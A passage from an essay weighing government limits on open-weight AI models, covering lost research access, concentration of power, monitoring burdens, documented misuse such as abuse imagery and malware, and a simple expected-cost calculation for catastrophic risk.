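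The order restricted a closed service, so it is only indirect evidence about limits on open weights. If a government stopped developers from publishing new weights, people could keep using the copies they had, but those copies would gradually fall behind. Anyone who wanted the newest abilities would have to use a closed model, so the next shutdown would affect more people. A limit meant to make AI safer could therefore make hospitals and small companies more dependent on a service that can be interrupted by one letter.

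Researchers would lose the chance to examine the newest models from the inside. They could still study older open models, but not the problems that appear only in the most capable systems. Developers could invite selected researchers to work on closed models under supervision. This would preserve some of the research, but a company would choose who examined its product, much as English printers once searched their own trade for illegal books.

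The Italian study suggests how this loss could grow. A student who expects to be refused access to the best models may choose another subject without applying. Nobody would record a refusal, so a review of the policy might conclude that few people had been turned away.

### Power and monitoring

A limit on open weights would strengthen the companies that sell closed models. They would still compete on price, but fewer customers could switch to a cheaper open model. Governments would gain power too. An official who deals with five companies can influence what millions of people use without asking a legislature, as the informal approvals of summer 2026 showed.

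Open weights spread power unequally, though. Few individuals can afford the chips to run a model the size of K3, while a company with a large data centre can run thousands of copies. Publishing the weights helps universities, smaller companies and poorer governments more than it helps a person with a laptop, and it also helps hostile governments.

The burden of monitoring depends on where officials apply the control. Checking the few companies that train the largest models would affect a small number of engineers. Checking who rents chips would cover many ordinary businesses, most of them with nothing to hide. Once a capable model fits on a home computer, officials could enforce a ban on its use only by inspecting what people keep and run on their own machines. That would be closer to Romania's typewriter rules than to England's licensing of twenty master printers. It would also be much more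 intrusive than either, because a personal computer also holds its owner's letters, photographs and accounts.

Governments therefore have a reason to keep controls focused on developers and chipmakers, even if some weights leak. Tracking down every copy would require much more surveillance and improve safety only a little, because the most determined users would also be the best at hiding.

### The cost of leaving weights free

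Releasing an open-weight model can also harm people who have never used it. The clearest harm so far is sexual abuse imagery. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and works to remove it, confirmed 1,286 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in the first half of 2025, compared with two in the first half of 2024. The count is not broken down by the program used, but Casper and his colleagues identified modified open image generators as the most common tools for making synthetic abuse images. Some offenders use pictures of real children, who get none of the benefits of openness.

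Criminals and spies have used open language models too. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team described a malicious program called LameHug, which it linked to a Russian military hacking group. The program used Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen to write commands, then ran them on the victim's computer to collect files. Hugging Face could have blocked the program, which reached Qwen through its online service, but nobody could have done so if the hackers had run their own copy of the model.

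Keeping models closed has not prevented such attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers working for the Chinese state had used its closed model Claude against about thirty organisations. But keeping the weights private let Anthropic see what the hackers were doing, ban their accounts and warn the victims.

As of 2026, the evidence that open-weight models have dangerous abilities is stronger than the evidence that they have caused large-scale damage. Researchers have used them to attack simulated networks and to turn published security fixes into working attacks on Firefox. Real attackers may be doing the same without anyone knowing which model they used, so the small number of confirmed cases doesn't prove that the harm is small.

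### How much the probability matters

Many advocates of limits care less about present misuse than about a catastrophe, such as an engineered disease that kills millions. They consider lost research and higher prices minor by comparison. The strength of this argument depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how much of the risk a limit would remove.

Let p be the yearly probability that someone uses a published model to cause a catastrophe, s the share of that risk that a limit would remove, H the harm, and C the yearly cost of the limit. The limit is worth having if p × s × H is greater than C, ignoring any new dangers it creates.

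Suppose a limit costs $20 billion a year and removes a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. The limit is worthwhile if p, the yearly chance of catastrophe without it, is above 2 per cent. That threshold would fall to 0.4 per cent if the limit removed half the risk, or to 0.2 per cent if it still removed a tenth but the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. These figures are invented, and money is a poor measure of millions of deaths, but they show why reasonable people disagree. In all three cases, the limit would be worthwhile to someone who puts p at 5 per cent but not to someone who puts it at 0.01 per cent.

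We have no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate p, so people have to rely on tests, comparisons and judgement. The value of s is also disputed. If other countries keep publishing similar models, an American limit may remove very little of the risk, even if the danger is large.

Some advocates go further and argue that if H includes the end of humanity, even a tiny probability justifies strict limits. But limits could also leave a government in control of the only powerful models, which it might use to make itself impossible to remove. If that outcome were as bad as the catastrophe, prices and lost research would hardly affect the calculation, and a limit would make sense only if it reduced the risk of catastrophe by more than it increased the risk of permanent dictatorship. With p at 1 per cent and s at a tenth, the limit prevents a tenth of a percentage point of risk a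 year, so it would do more harm than good if it raised the yearly risk of dictatorship by more than that.

Uncertainty about these numbers is some reason to wait before publishing weights, because a government can lift a limit later but nobody can recall published weights. But past governments found limits harder to lift than this suggests. Napoleon's limit on printers lasted sixty years, partly because the licence-holders defended it. England's Licensing Act ended more easily, partly because it had an expiry date.
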